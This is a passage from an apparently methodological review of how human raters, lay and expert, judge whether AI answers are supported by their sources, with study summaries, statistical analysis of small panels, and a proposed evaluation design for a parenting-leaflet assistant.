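The better answer gained 81 choices overall, so at least 12 more must have come from workers who had been neutral. Łajewska and Balog write in their introduction that source attribution had the strongest effect on trust, but factual grounding produced more switches. The gap between 27 and 19 is too small to rank the three types, and each type had its own questions. The coverage questions were often matters of opinion, such as the best Marvel film, where a reader can see how much an answer covers without help.

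Only the first two rows concern whether a source supports the answer. In those rows, workers switched in 50 of 200 cases after learning that no source supported the answer they had trusted, which suggests they hadn't noticed the lack of support.

Workers may also have switched to follow the notes. The notes contained a verdict on the weaker answer and were the only thing that changed between the two rounds, so workers could easily guess which answer the researchers thought was better. A group that received false notes, or judged the same pair twice without notes, would have shown how many switches came from obedience or second thoughts. The researchers also asked about trust, and a worker who stops trusting an answer may still like it better.

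After the explanations, 135 judgements (45%) still didn't favour the better answer. The workers' written comments give several reasons. Some found the weaker answer clearer, or easier to act on because it named practical resources. Specific examples made an answer seem trustworthy whether or not they were accurate. Some workers relied on what they already knew, and one who knew nothing about the topic saw "no real difference" between the answers.

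A few comments show directly that some workers didn't mind a missing source. One wrote that "sources are not needed for subjective questions", and another didn't care about an answer's sources for the same reason. But on factual questions, some workers distrusted figures they couldn't verify. Whether people mind a missing source may therefore depend on the question. For example, a source is more useful to a parent asking about honey than to someone asking about Marvel films.

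The 300 pairs of judgements came from only 21 workers. Six of them completed all five sets of questions and so supplied 180 pairs, or 60% of the total. If those six were unusually attentive, or unusually obedient, the overall result would mostly reflect their habits. On a separate control question about what each answer covered, workers were right in 425 of 600 cases, so some of them probably hadn't read the answers closely.

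### Raters miss errors even when they look for them

Another way to test whether raters notice errors is to ask them to mark the errors they find, then compare their marks with a more careful check. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) did this with long-outdated models, including Falcon 40B and Llama 2 13B. The error rates don't describe current systems, but the results on how people read confident prose may still apply.

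The models summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions from specifications and answered "how to" questions. In the first of two experiments, one group of crowd workers scored 900 texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Another group marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error. The two relevant kinds are *factuality* errors, which are false claims about the world, and *inconsistency* errors, which misstate or change information in the request. For a summary, the request includes the whole article. Hosking and colleagues note that others call this kind of consistency faithfulness. It is close to groundedness as defined above, except for the "how to" questions, which came with no source.

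The researchers then used a Lasso regression, a method that predicts the overall score from the errors and sets the weight of unhelpful predictors to zero. Each remaining weight estimates how far the score falls when a text has that error. Refusing a reasonable request had the largest weight, while factual errors and inconsistency had much smaller ones. Four kinds of error had zero weight, but these occurred in under 1% of the texts, so the method would have been unlikely to detect their effect.

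A small weight on consistency could mean that the people giving overall scores missed the errors, or that they saw them and took off little. The estimated weight would also shrink if the second group missed most of the inconsistent texts, because many texts labelled "consistent" would then be inconsistent. This would happen even if scorers cared a great deal about consistency.

The second experiment shows that the marks did miss a lot. The researchers added hidden instructions that made the models write cautiously or assertively, or in simpler or more complex language, and collected 1,500 new texts. Crowd workers again marked errors. The researchers also checked 300 of the texts themselves. These are the shares of texts with each error, leaving out refusals:

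| Hidden instruction | Inconsistency: crowd | Inconsistency: researchers | Factuality: crowd | Factuality: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 15.2% | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Write cautiously | 8.5% | 14.6% | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Write assertively | 2.6% | 19.3% | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Workers marked about three times as many inconsistency errors in the cautious texts as in the assertive ones, although the researchers found slightly fewer in the cautious texts. Even if every mark was right, workers caught only about one in seven of the inconsistent assertive texts, compared with more than half of the inconsistent cautious ones.

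The researchers' own figures come from few texts. The percentages match counts such as 9 of 59 texts with no added instruction and 11 of 57 assertive ones, so we can't conclude that assertive texts are more likely to contain errors. The researchers also knew what they were testing, and they acknowledge that their labels aren't strictly unbiased.

This experiment is better evidence than the regression that raters fail to notice errors, because the workers only had to say whether an error was present, not weigh it against a pleasant style. Their instructions told them to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia, but they probably had little time to do so. The job paid 60p for a pair of texts, and the median pay across the experiments was just over £13 an hour, which works out to less than three minutes to read the request and both texts and check each text for a list of errors.

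The totals also leave out some errors that workers noticed, because the researchers used only the most common answer among about four workers for each text. An error that only one of them caught was not counted, though a product with thousands of readers might benefit from that one person's complaint.

Raters' general impression of a text can also affect how they judge its accuracy. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers a response to a different request. Workers correctly marked these responses as irrelevant, but they also marked them as containing more factual errors, even though being off topic doesn't make a statement false. Raters may therefore be more likely to see errors in an answer they dislike and less likely to see them in one they like. Perceived assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, though this can't show whether confident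 wording raised the quality scores or good answers sounded more confident.

The researchers also asked the error-markers for an overall score, to see whether looking for errors first would change it. These scores correlated more strongly with the marked errors than the other group's scores did, and Hosking and colleagues take this as confirmation that looking for errors had primed people. But each error-marker's score was compared with their own marks, whereas the other group's scores were compared with marks made by different people. Someone who thinks a text is inaccurate will mark an error and give a low score, so the correlation would be higher even without priming.

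Across the five sources of text in the first experiment, average scores barely differed between people who only gave a score (3.65) and people who had looked for errors (3.59). The first group rated Falcon 40B highest, while the second favored MPT 30B, which had fewer marked inconsistency errors (3.1% against 8.1%). But Falcon's lead in the first group was only 0.03 points, so chance could easily have produced the change.

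### Minding errors and missing them anyway

Asking the same people about both correctness and preference helps separate the explanations. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023), 12 programmers compared ChatGPT's answers with human answers from the programming forum. They failed to identify incorrect answers 39% of the time. They preferred ChatGPT's answer in 35% of comparisons, and 77% of those answers were incorrect.

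The published percentages count the programmers' preferences separately from their judgements of correctness, so they don't show how many of the preferred incorrect answers the programmers had recognised as incorrect. Without that figure, we can't tell whether the programmers missed the errors or noticed them and didn't mind.

The interviews suggest that the programmers didn't notice the errors. Ten of the 12 named correctness as the main reason for their preferences, so they evidently cared about it. When the researchers asked why they had missed errors, seven pointed to ChatGPT's logical explanations and comprehensive, readable answers. All of them had run at least some of the code. People aren't always right about their own reasons, but these explanations are consistent with wanting a correct answer and mistaking a well-written one for it.

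*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) offers a more direct comparison. Ten scientists judged a system's answers to questions about papers they had written, first freely and then with a checklist of possible errors. All ten spotted misinterpretations of their work without the checklist, but only one spotted made-up citation details, such as wrong authors or dates. They reported these citation errors eight more times when using the checklist.

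These scientists knew the sources as well as anyone could, so ignorance of the subject can't explain the change. In the free evaluation, they either missed the citation details or thought them too minor to mention. The checklist may have prompted them to report faults they would otherwise have let pass, in which case the free evaluation understates what they noticed.

Ordinary conversations show a weaker version of the same pattern. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes a fact-check of 12 model responses that contained factual claims. Nine of the responses had at least one error. Most errors were plausible, such as a slightly wrong number or an invented book attributed to a real author. In two cases, the user picked the option with the most mistakes. Another user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the model until it invented something.

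### Few people open the references

Readers can tell that a cited page doesn't support a claim only if they look at the page or already know what it contains. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, measured how often people looked at cited pages. They asked 12 undergraduates to use nine chat systems, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, and to judge how accurate the answers were. The instructions didn't mention references, so that students would consult them only if they wanted to.

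The rates of hovering over references and clicking on them stayed below 25% on every system, with ChatGPT the highest at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction was still mostly above 4 out of 5, and students often agreed with an answer without looking at its references. They did this even with systems such as Qwen, whose references had scored poorly in the researchers' quality check.

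The paper doesn't specify whether the click percentages count answers or individual references. ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer. If students clicked on 12% of its references, they opened about one per answer, which is a reasonable spot check. If they clicked in 12% of answers, they left 88% of answers unchecked. The systems also date from July 2025, and 12 students from one university can't represent chatbot users in general.

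In a larger experiment by Ding and colleagues, participants checked citations on 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or just under 10%. Moving the mouse over a citation, which displayed its web address, was enough to count as checking. More than half of the participants who saw citations never checked one.

When people checked a random citation, their average trust in the answer was 7.55 out of 10, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers with no citations. Citations usually raise trust, but they didn't for this group. This fits the explanation that random citations raise trust when people don't notice they are irrelevant. However, participants chose whether to check, and those who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to do so.

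Low checking rates don't show whether people fail to notice unfaithful answers or don't much care about them. They seem to favour the first explanation, since people who don't look can't see the problem, but indifference could also be why they don't look. A student who wants a rough idea of why leaves change colour has little reason to open nine web pages. Someone asking about a drug dose has more reason to check, but may still skip the references because they wrongly trust an answer that sounds right.

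*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports experiments in which people who checked sources usually benefited. In the first study, participants thought aloud while using ChatGPT to answer factual questions. In 11 cases, they reached the right answer even though ChatGPT gave a wrong one, and they had checked sources in seven of those. But in four of 30 cases, people looked at the sources and still ended up with ChatGPT's wrong answer.

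### Colouring the unsupported phrases

Software can mark which parts of an answer the source supports, so that readers don't have to check the source themselves. *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) tested such marks in two experiments, each with 104 IBM employees. In the first, participants read a question about Beyoncé's films, a passage adapted from Wikipedia and an answer written by the researchers. About half of the answer contradicted the passage. Participants rated the answer's accuracy and their trust in the system behind it, both from 1 to 7.

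They then saw six marked versions of the same answer. Some coloured every phrase or term from red (unsupported) to green (supported), some coloured only the unsupported parts, and others added numerical scores. The second experiment used a medical question and a workplace one, and a program calculated the scores.

Marks raised average trust from 2.63 to between 3.21 and 3.62 in the first experiment. In the second, trust rose from 2.75 to as much as 3.67, and the increase was significant for five of the six designs. People trusted the system more even after it had coloured half of its answer red. They were rating the system, not the answer, and a system that marks its errors is more useful than one that leaves them unmarked.

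The researchers then divided participants by how accurate they had thought the unmarked answer was:

| Rating of the unmarked answer's accuracy | First experiment | Second experiment | Trust after seeing the marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 87 people | 91 people | Rose |
| 5–7 | 17 people | 13 people | Fell |

Do and colleagues interpret the second row as showing people who had overlooked the errors and lost trust once they saw them. The first row shows that people notice errors fairly often under good conditions. When they had a short source beside the answer and were told to judge accuracy, at least five in six rated a half-wrong answer no higher than the midpoint.

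The split is weaker evidence than it looks. Unusually high or low ratings tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, so when participants are divided by their first ratings, the low group's ratings would tend to rise and the high group's to fall even if the marks had no effect. Everyone saw the unmarked answer first, so the study had no comparison group to show how ratings change without marks. The groups of 17 and 13 are also small, and the researchers present the analysis as exploratory.

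Participants preferred most of the marked designs to the unmarked answer. When they ranked all seven versions in the second experiment, the version with every phrase coloured had an average rank of 2.56, where 1 is best, compared with 5.14 for the unmarked answer. They wanted to know what the source supported, at least when an experiment had drawn their attention to it. But they liked marks less when there were too many. The version with a separate score for each term ranked as low as the unmarked answer, and participants found that the scores made the answer harder to check.

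Li and Aral found the opposite effect on trust in their experiment on AI search. Coloured highlighting reduced both trust and willingness to share, even when it marked high-confidence passages as well as low-confidence ones. The colours showed the model's confidence rather than support from a source, and participants had no passage to check the answer against. The colours were probably their first sign of a problem, whereas most of Do and colleagues' participants had already seen errors and the marks confirmed what they knew. The few people in Do and colleagues' experiments who had thought the answer accurate lost trust in a similar way.

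Extra information can also persuade people without helping them to judge. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave people hard science and mathematics problems with an AI answer that was wrong half the time. The study tested whether people could tell if the answer was correct, not whether a source supported it, but the participants resembled raters without a source because they mostly couldn't check the answer. With the answer alone, they judged it correctly 53.8% of the time, barely better than guessing. When they also saw arguments for and against the answer, this rose to 60.4%.

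Seeing only an argument in favour of an answer made people more likely to accept it, whether it was correct or wrong. They accepted 75% of correct answers, up from 61%, and, by calculation from the published figures, about 58% of wrong ones, up from 53%. Each group had only 25 people, so the smaller changes could be chance. In a test of whether a source supports an answer, raters may mistake a fluent explanation of why the answer is right for evidence that the source supports it.

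### An experiment that would separate the two

Most of these results suggest that raters don't notice when an answer is unfaithful, rather than that they notice and don't mind. People miss errors even when asked to find them, and many revise their judgement when someone points the errors out. The comments about subjective questions suggest that raters don't mind, and low checking rates fit either explanation. But the studies that showed people evidence mostly measured trust or correctness, and none of them varied only how well an answer was supported and then asked which answer people preferred.

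In the second study of *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 308 people answered factual questions with help from a fictional AI system called Theta. The researchers independently varied whether Theta's answer was correct, whether it included an explanation and whether it included links to sources, to see how each feature changed people's reliance on right and wrong answers. A test of preference could adapt this design by varying whether the answer is supported instead of whether it is correct, and whether it comes with evidence instead of whether it comes with an explanation.

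For the honey question, the leaflet team could pair the dry quotation with one of two friendly replies. Both would tell the mother that her daughter is too young for the muffin, but one would end with the leaflet's advice, "Most children can have honey once they turn one," while the other would contradict it with "Most children can have honey once they're ten months." The two replies would match in tone, length and citation.

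The team would randomly assign parents to see the pair of answers either alone or with the relevant line of the leaflet beside each claim. No verdict would accompany these lines, so parents couldn't just follow a label. A third group would see equally prominent lines from elsewhere in the leaflet, to check whether any official-looking text makes people more cautious. Everyone would first say which answer they preferred, with "both" and "neither" as separate options, and then mark any sentence that the leaflet didn't support.

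Suppose, leaving aside "both" and "neither", that these were the results:

| Friendly reply | Share preferring it to the quotation, no evidence | Share preferring it, relevant lines shown |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 75% | 75% |
| Contradicts the leaflet | 70% | 30% |

The contradiction lowers the share of parents who choose the reply by only 5 points without evidence, but by 45 points with it. The 40-point difference would show how much of the reply's success came from parents not noticing the contradiction. The remaining 30% chose the reply with the relevant line in front of them, and the final question helps explain why. Parents who can point to the false sentence noticed it but didn't mind enough to change their choice, while those who can't may have ignored the evidence.

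If the figure were 70% in both columns and most parents could identify the false sentence, the better explanation would be that they didn't mind it. The final question isn't enough to show this on its own, because it may prompt parents to look again and find an error they missed while voting. Random assignment avoids this problem in the main comparison, since each parent votes before anyone mentions support.

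To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points, the team would need about 390 independent votes per group, or more if each parent judged several pairs. It would also need many questions besides the one about honey. It should include true additions such as the botulism sentence, because people may reject a contradiction but welcome a useful fact from outside the source. The team could also add questions of taste to test whether the workers who dismissed sources for Marvel films were typical.

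## What can a small expert panel show?

Any parent who reads the leaflet can see that "ten months" contradicts it. Other answers take more knowledge to check. Suppose a leaflet tells parents to keep dairy products away from a baby with a milk allergy, and an answer says to avoid ghee. A dietitian knows that ghee is clarified butter and accepts the answer, while a parent comparing the two texts may mark it as unsupported. Teams therefore often use an expert panel, usually three to ten people who know the subject.

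Panels stay small because experts are scarce and expensive. Experts also aren't the intended readers. A dietitian can tell whether the advice about ghee is right, but parents know better which version they find easy to follow.

### Experts and lay raters on the same answers

*Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI* (Feustel, Rach and colleagues, 2025) compared the two groups directly. The researchers took conversations in which people asked a computer system to explain its predictions about loan applications or diabetes risk. The original system answered by filling in templates. The researchers had one of OpenAI's GPT-4 models answer the same questions in a conversational tone, using only the information in the prompt.

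Nine experts and 11 lay people rated both kinds of answer in up to 20 conversations, on a scale from 1 to 5. The experts were AI researchers and practitioners, so they understood how such predictions work but didn't necessarily know much about diabetes. One of the ratings was for "factual correctness". Raters had to judge it from the information on the screen and count anything else as incorrect, however plausible, which makes it close to groundedness:

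| Type of explanation | Experts: template | Experts: model | Lay: template | Lay: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background knowledge | 4.52 | 4.60 | 4.09 | 4.29 |
| Similar cases | 4.60 | 4.20 | 3.17 | 3.80 |
| What would change the result | 4.49 | 3.68 | 3.17 | 3.77 |
| Which facts mattered most | 4.55 | 2.35 | 3.91 | 3.29 |
| All | 4.54 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.79 |

Experts rated the model's answers as less correct than the templates, and the difference was statistically significant. Lay raters rated the model's answers as slightly more correct, but that difference wasn't significant (p = 0.42), so they may have seen no difference.

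Experts and lay raters gave the model's answers almost the same overall score, 3.82 and 3.79, which is little sign that experts caught errors lay raters missed. But lay raters scored the templates nearly a point lower than experts did. Feustel and colleagues acknowledge that the templates were sometimes technical and unpolished. Lay raters may have failed to recognise that the clumsy template answers were accurate, rather than been fooled by the model's fluency.

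Explanations of which facts mattered most are the exception. They describe a bar chart whose axis the researchers had flipped to make it easier for lay people to read. The model sometimes described the bars as if the axis had not been flipped. Experts rated these answers 2.35, and lay raters 3.29. The expert figure rests on 20 ratings of five answers, so a few raters or answers could have changed it a lot. Lay raters leaned towards the templates here too, perhaps because the templates referred them to the graph on the screen.

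Both groups still preferred the model's answers overall. If the researchers had asked the experts only for their preference, they would have missed the experts' doubts about correctness. A preference vote therefore doesn't show whether an answer is supported, even when the voters are experts.

### What a handful of votes can establish

Suppose five experts each compare the leaflet assistant's friendly version with its copying version, and all five prefer the friendly one. If experts had no real preference, each would be equally likely to choose either version. The probability that all five would agree, in either direction, is

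2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625

This calculation is a two-sided sign test. The p-value is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so five experts with one vote each can't produce a significant result, even if they all agree. Six experts who all agree can, with p = 0.031.

More votes may still leave a lot of uncertainty. If the friendly version wins 14 of 20 independent votes, its share is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 48% to 85%. Experts might be evenly split, or a large majority might prefer the friendly version.

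The team could ask each of its five experts about 40 questions and collect 200 votes. But votes from the same person tend to be alike, because an expert who dislikes chatty medical advice will dislike it on question after question. With k raters, m votes from each and a correlation of ρ between two votes by the same rater, the votes are worth about

km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent judgements. If ρ is 0.1, the 200 votes are worth 200 / 4.9, or about 41. That correlation isn't extreme. It describes a panel whose members' personal shares typically differ from the average by about 15 percentage points.

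With 41 independent judgements, the team has about a three in four chance of detecting a true preference of 70%, but only about a one in four chance of detecting one of 60%. Adding questions would hardly help, because five raters' votes are equivalent to no more than k/ρ = 50 independent judgements, however many questions they judge. Ten experts with 20 questions each would also cast 200 votes, but those votes would be equivalent to about 69 independent judgements.

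Some researchers report their panel's statistical power, which is the probability of detecting a real difference of an assumed size. *JUDGEBERT* (2025), on automatic measures of whether a reworded legal sentence keeps its meaning, used five experts and reports a power of 0.33 for comparing the two best measures. A study with that power misses such a difference about two times out of three. For a panel of 15 who rated simulated counselling, *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) reports simulated power between 0.86 and 1.00 on three outcomes. The larger panel may explain the higher power, but so may larger differences, which are easier to detect.

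### Raters and questions vary separately

A total of 70% can come from very different panels. Here are two in which each expert judged 40 questions:

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Expert 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A: prefers friendly version | 60% | 65% | 70% | 75% | 80% | 70% |
| Panel B: prefers friendly version | 45% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 95% | 70% |

If the team treats each expert's share as one measurement, the 95% interval for the average is 60% to 80% for panel A and 42% to 98% for panel B. Panel A provides good evidence that similar experts would prefer the friendly version on these questions. It can do so despite the limit of the sign test because the team measured how strongly each expert leans as well as the direction. Panel B's result depends heavily on which experts happened to join.

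Questions vary too. Experts might like a friendly tone in an answer about weaning but not in one about a fever. Forty questions about weaning would then give a misleading result however many experts judged them. A mixed-effects model handles both kinds of variation at once. For rater i and question j, it can take the form

log-odds of preferring the friendly version = μ + rᵢ + qⱼ

Here μ is the average preference, rᵢ is how much rater i differs from that average, and qⱼ is how much preference on question j differs from it. The uncertainty in μ depends on the number of raters and the number of questions, so many ratings can't make up for having few raters or few questions.

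In *SpheriCity* (Qayyum, Werner and colleagues, 2026), six sustainability experts rated answers to 13 questions about city recycling and waste reports. Each question had three answers, produced by three ways of searching the reports, and the experts rated each answer on 15 statements, giving 3,510 ratings in total. The researchers fitted a model with separate terms for experts and questions. They found that answers based on passages similar in meaning to the question scored 0.33 points higher for accuracy, on a five-point scale, than answers based on links between the places, policies and materials named in the reports. The researchers treat these figures as indications of direction, not firm estimates, which is sensible with six raters and 13 questions.

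### Six diabetes clinicians and 864 ratings

Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026) report a larger dataset in *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses*. They built 12 cases from real glucose-sensor readings and invented patient descriptions. Six senior clinicians in Britain each answered 24 questions about two of the cases, as if writing to a patient. A system based on GPT-5.1, given excerpts from guidelines and patient materials, answered the same questions. Three of the clinicians then rated each answer without being told who had written it, and nobody rated their own.

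The system scored 4.37 out of 5 and the clinicians 3.58. The estimated difference was 0.78 points, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 0.87. The difference was largest for empathy, at 1.06 points, and smaller for clinical accuracy, at 0.56.

The interval is probably too narrow for a claim about clinicians in general. The statistical model accounts for some clinicians scoring everything higher or lower than others do, but not for differences in how much they favour the system's answers. If that preference varied between clinicians with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, having only six of them would widen the interval to roughly 0.4 to 1.2, with the system still ahead. The system also outscored each of the six clinicians who wrote answers (sign test, p = 0.031).

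The system won clearly, but the study doesn't show why. The system's answers averaged 211 words and the clinicians' averaged 73, although adjusting for length didn't account for the gap in ratings. The blinding mostly failed, since in 80.7% of ratings the raters correctly identified whether a person or a model had written the answer. Knowing this may have led them to favour the system or their colleagues. The raters had also written the clinicians' answers, and several people who wrote or rated answers are co-authors of the paper.

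The comparison also can't show whether these experts prefer grounded answers. Both sides had the patient's details, only the system had the retrieved excerpts, and nobody rated whether the excerpts supported its answers. To measure the effect of grounding, the researchers would need to compare the same model with and without the excerpts.

### What agreement statistics measure

Researchers often report how well a panel's members agree. Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement they observe, Dₒ, with the disagreement they would expect if raters' scores had nothing to do with the particular answer, Dₑ:

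α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

When nearly every answer gets a top score, raters can agree most of the time and still have an alpha near 0. *The Coverage Illusion* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) reports an example from the Danish National Encyclopedia's question-answering system. Three annotators scored 100 answers for faithfulness to the retrieved articles. The mean score was 4.78 out of 5, and alpha was 0.01. Scores for relevance and retrieval quality were more spread out, and their alphas were 0.50 and 0.60, respectively.

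Suppose each of three annotators gives 78 answers a 5 and 22 answers a 4, for a mean of 4.78. If all three give the 4s to the same 22 answers, alpha is 1. If each picks 22 answers at random, any two annotators still agree on about 66% of the answers, but alpha is close to 0.

Hussain and Nielbo attribute their result to this ceiling effect and write that even perfectly consistent annotators would get an alpha near 0 if almost every answer had the same score. But perfectly consistent annotators have no observed disagreement, so their alpha is 1 unless all the answers get the same score. A ceiling makes alpha sensitive to the scores of the few imperfect answers, but an alpha of 0.01 still means that the annotators didn't agree on which answers those were.

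Their average score still had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the scores of a model judge. A correlation that high would be very unlikely with an alpha of 0.01 if the three annotators were equally reliable. One annotator may have noticed many of the lapses that lowered the judge's scores, while the other two gave almost every answer a 5. The human scores support the conclusion that most answers were well grounded, but they are not a reliable way to identify the poorly grounded ones.

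A ceiling effect can't explain all low agreement. In the study by Feustel and colleagues, raters hardly agreed on whether an explanation was correct, although the lay averages were well below the top of the scale. Alpha for factual correctness, calculated from the three most consistent raters in each group, was 0.018 for experts and 0.036 for lay raters. Agreement on whether an explanation was useful was fairly good, with alphas of 0.556 for experts and 0.421 for lay raters by the same calculation.

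The diabetes clinicians showed a similar pattern. Guo and colleagues used the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores reflects real differences between answers. For a single clinician's rating, it was 0.087 for clinical accuracy and 0.324 for empathy. If R is the reliability of one rating, the average of k ratings has a reliability of

kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

With three clinicians, this gives about 0.22 for accuracy and 0.59 for empathy. To reach 0.7, a common target, the researchers would need 25 clinicians per answer for accuracy and five for empathy. A panel of five could therefore identify empathetic answers fairly reliably, but not accurate ones, at least with a five-point scale and no list of claims to check.

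Raters may also disagree because they interpret a criterion differently. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three evaluators from the research team judged answers from four chatbots over three rounds. One evaluator gave an answer about a train journey the lowest score for relevance because it had no timetable. Another made nearly the same complaint but gave it the middle score, and the third gave it full marks. The evaluators also mixed up criteria. In the first round, for example, their explanations for groundedness scores were sometimes about depth.

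### Ten users and 21 users

Small groups of ordinary users raise the same statistical problems as expert panels. Ahalpara (2025), in *Tell Me*, asked ten working professionals to compare a wellbeing assistant with and without retrieval from a collection of counselling conversations. They didn't know which version was which. These were their average scores out of 5:

| | With retrieval | Without retrieval |
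|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Groundedness | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Overall | 3.8 | 3.6 |

These scores are weak evidence that people preferred one version but thought the other was better grounded. The published averages and standard deviations are consistent with one whole-number score from each person. If so, the overall lead of 0.2 is a total of two points across ten people, and so is the deficit in groundedness. A single participant who changed a score by two points could erase either difference.

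The standard deviations for groundedness were above 0.9, so the difference of 0.2 has a margin of error of very roughly 0.7 to 0.9 points. Retrieval could have made the assistant seem noticeably more grounded, noticeably less grounded, or about the same. The paper doesn't mention showing participants the retrieved conversations, so they were probably rating perceived groundedness.

A small sample can be enough to detect a large preference. In *Can Virtual Agents Care?*, Truong, Mach and colleagues (2026) asked 21 students in Vietnam and Australia to talk to two versions of a wellbeing agent, and 19 preferred the version with retrieval. The 95% interval for that share runs from about 71% to 97%, so chance is very unlikely to explain the result.

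Yet the result doesn't show that people prefer answers with retrieved support, because the winning version also had a memory of earlier conversations and a safety filter. One student liked it because it remembered their degree and hobbies, which is more likely due to memory than retrieval. More participants would make the 90% figure more precise, but to isolate the effect of retrieval, the researchers would need to test a version with memory and the safety filter but no retrieval.

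The difference in effectiveness was small (3.79 against 3.57) and not significant even with a one-sided test (p = 0.089). Truong and colleagues attribute the lack of a significant difference within each country to ceiling effects, but an average of 3.79 out of 5 leaves plenty of room for higher scores. They also conclude that the benefits were consistent across cultures, though a study with 10 students in one country and 11 in the other could easily have missed a sizeable difference.

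### Finding a problem takes fewer people than counting it

Experts can identify specific errors that average ratings don't reveal. In the diabetes study, clinicians flagged a major safety concern in 3 of 432 ratings for each side. But when they explained their flags, 15 of the 23 comments were about who qualifies for GLP-1 drugs under National Health Service rules on body mass index, and 13 of those 15 concerned the system's answers. One clinician who knows the rule can find such an error, which hundreds of lay votes might miss, and a developer can then look up the rule and correct the system.

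The same comments are weak evidence of how common the problem is, because explanations were optional and clinicians gave them for only 23 of 88 flags. They may have explained flags more often when they thought a model had written the answer.

When experts reliably recognise a fault, the number of answers they review matters more than the number of experts. If a fault affects 5% of answers, a sample of 40 has an 87% chance of including at least one case. If the panel finds no faults in 40 answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 7%.

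The sustainability experts in the study by Qayyum and colleagues noticed that some answers treated Florida as a city and that one answer about Southeast Asia cited Panama City in Panama. These mistakes quickly damaged their trust. The experts also wanted to see sources, and found answers that named the report and page more credible. In an earlier workshop, three experts preferred partial answers they could verify to fuller answers with unsupported details.

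These comments help explain why experts who have to justify their advice might value a source more than casual users do. They don't show how much visible sources change experts' choices, because the researchers didn't present the same answers with and without sources. People may also say they want page references but seldom open them, as most participants did in the trial by Ding and colleagues.

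Evaluators who know research methods can still make errors. Oliveira and colleagues describe evaluators who treated long answers and long reference lists as signs of quality, even when the references were irrelevant or the links were broken. In the last round, the researchers asked about things that don't exist, including a UNESCO charter on AI education. Gemini correctly answered that there was no such charter but then listed changes UNESCO had supposedly made in the field. The researchers considered the list speculative and misleading, but none of the three evaluators reported it. The evaluators were academics in communication technology and didn't specialize in every topic they judged. With only three evaluators and no comparison group, the study can show that such lapses happen, but not how often or whether subject experts would do better.

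### A panel of five for the leaflet assistant

The leaflet team could use five experts mainly to check support and safety, and ask a larger group of parents which version they prefer. It might recruit two health visitors, a children's dietitian, a GP and a pharmacist, none of whom wrote the leaflets or helped to build the assistant. The study could then run as follows:

1. Before collecting any ratings, the team chooses one main outcome: the share of each version's answers with at least one claim that the leaflet doesn't support.
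2. It selects 120 real questions from parents, spread over all the leaflets, and gets an answer to each from the friendly version and the copying version.
3. Three experts judge each question. Five people form ten different groups of three, so each group takes 12 questions and each expert judges 72.
4. The team adds 12 questions with planted errors, such as a changed age or a missing condition, and gives these to all five experts.
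5. The experts discuss three worked examples together and practise on three more.
6. They choose which answer they would rather give a parent, with "both" and "neither" as separate options. A week later, they see the answers again beside the leaflet and mark each claim as supported, missing from the leaflet or contradicted by it.
7. They write a reason for every claim that they don't mark as supported. Only after everyone has finished do they discuss disagreements, and the team keeps the original judgements.

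Published guidance supports numbers of roughly this size. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which covers testing whether a model can replace human annotators, recommends at least 100 items and finds that three annotations per item are enough. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) describes a panel of five junior physicians who rated summaries of medical records. Its planners calculated that at least five raters would each need to complete 84 evaluations, which happens to be the total number of questions here (72 ordinary and 12 planted). The physicians trained on three shared examples and practised on three more. Neither paper's numbers were meant for comparing support between two versions of an assistant, so the team should run a small pilot and use simulation to estimate its own statistical power.

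The planted errors show whether the experts are noticing problems. If the experts spot the error in 48 out of 60 chances, an answer that nobody flags may still contain one. The questions with planted errors also provide some clearly bad answers, which makes agreement between the experts easier to measure if nearly all the real answers are good. The team should leave these questions out when it calculates how often the assistant makes mistakes.

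Suppose the panel finds unsupported claims in 6 of the friendly version's 120 answers, a rate of 5% with a 95% interval from about 2% to 10%. If the copying version has none, the team has fairly good evidence that rewording introduces errors, and six examples to learn from. If only one of the three experts marks a claim as contradicting the leaflet, the team should check the claim against the leaflet rather than go by majority vote.

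The experts' preferences deserve more caution. With a correlation of 0.1 between votes from the same expert, their 360 votes carry only about as much information as 44 independent ones. The team should publish each expert's share next to the total, so readers can tell whether the panel resembles panel A or panel B. Even a consistent result would show only what these professionals would give parents, which may differ from what parents would choose for themselves.

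If the team later needs to check thousands of answers, it can combine the panel's ratings with a model's. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) proposes a two-stage design in which a model rates every answer and people rate a sample. The human ratings are used to correct the estimate based on the model's ratings, and people rate more of the kinds of answer where the model predicts human judgements poorly. For the leaflet assistant, a model might reliably detect a changed age but be less reliable at judging whether advice about dairy covers ghee, so the dietitian should spend more of her time on answers like the one about dairy.

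## What happens when preference votes train or judge models?

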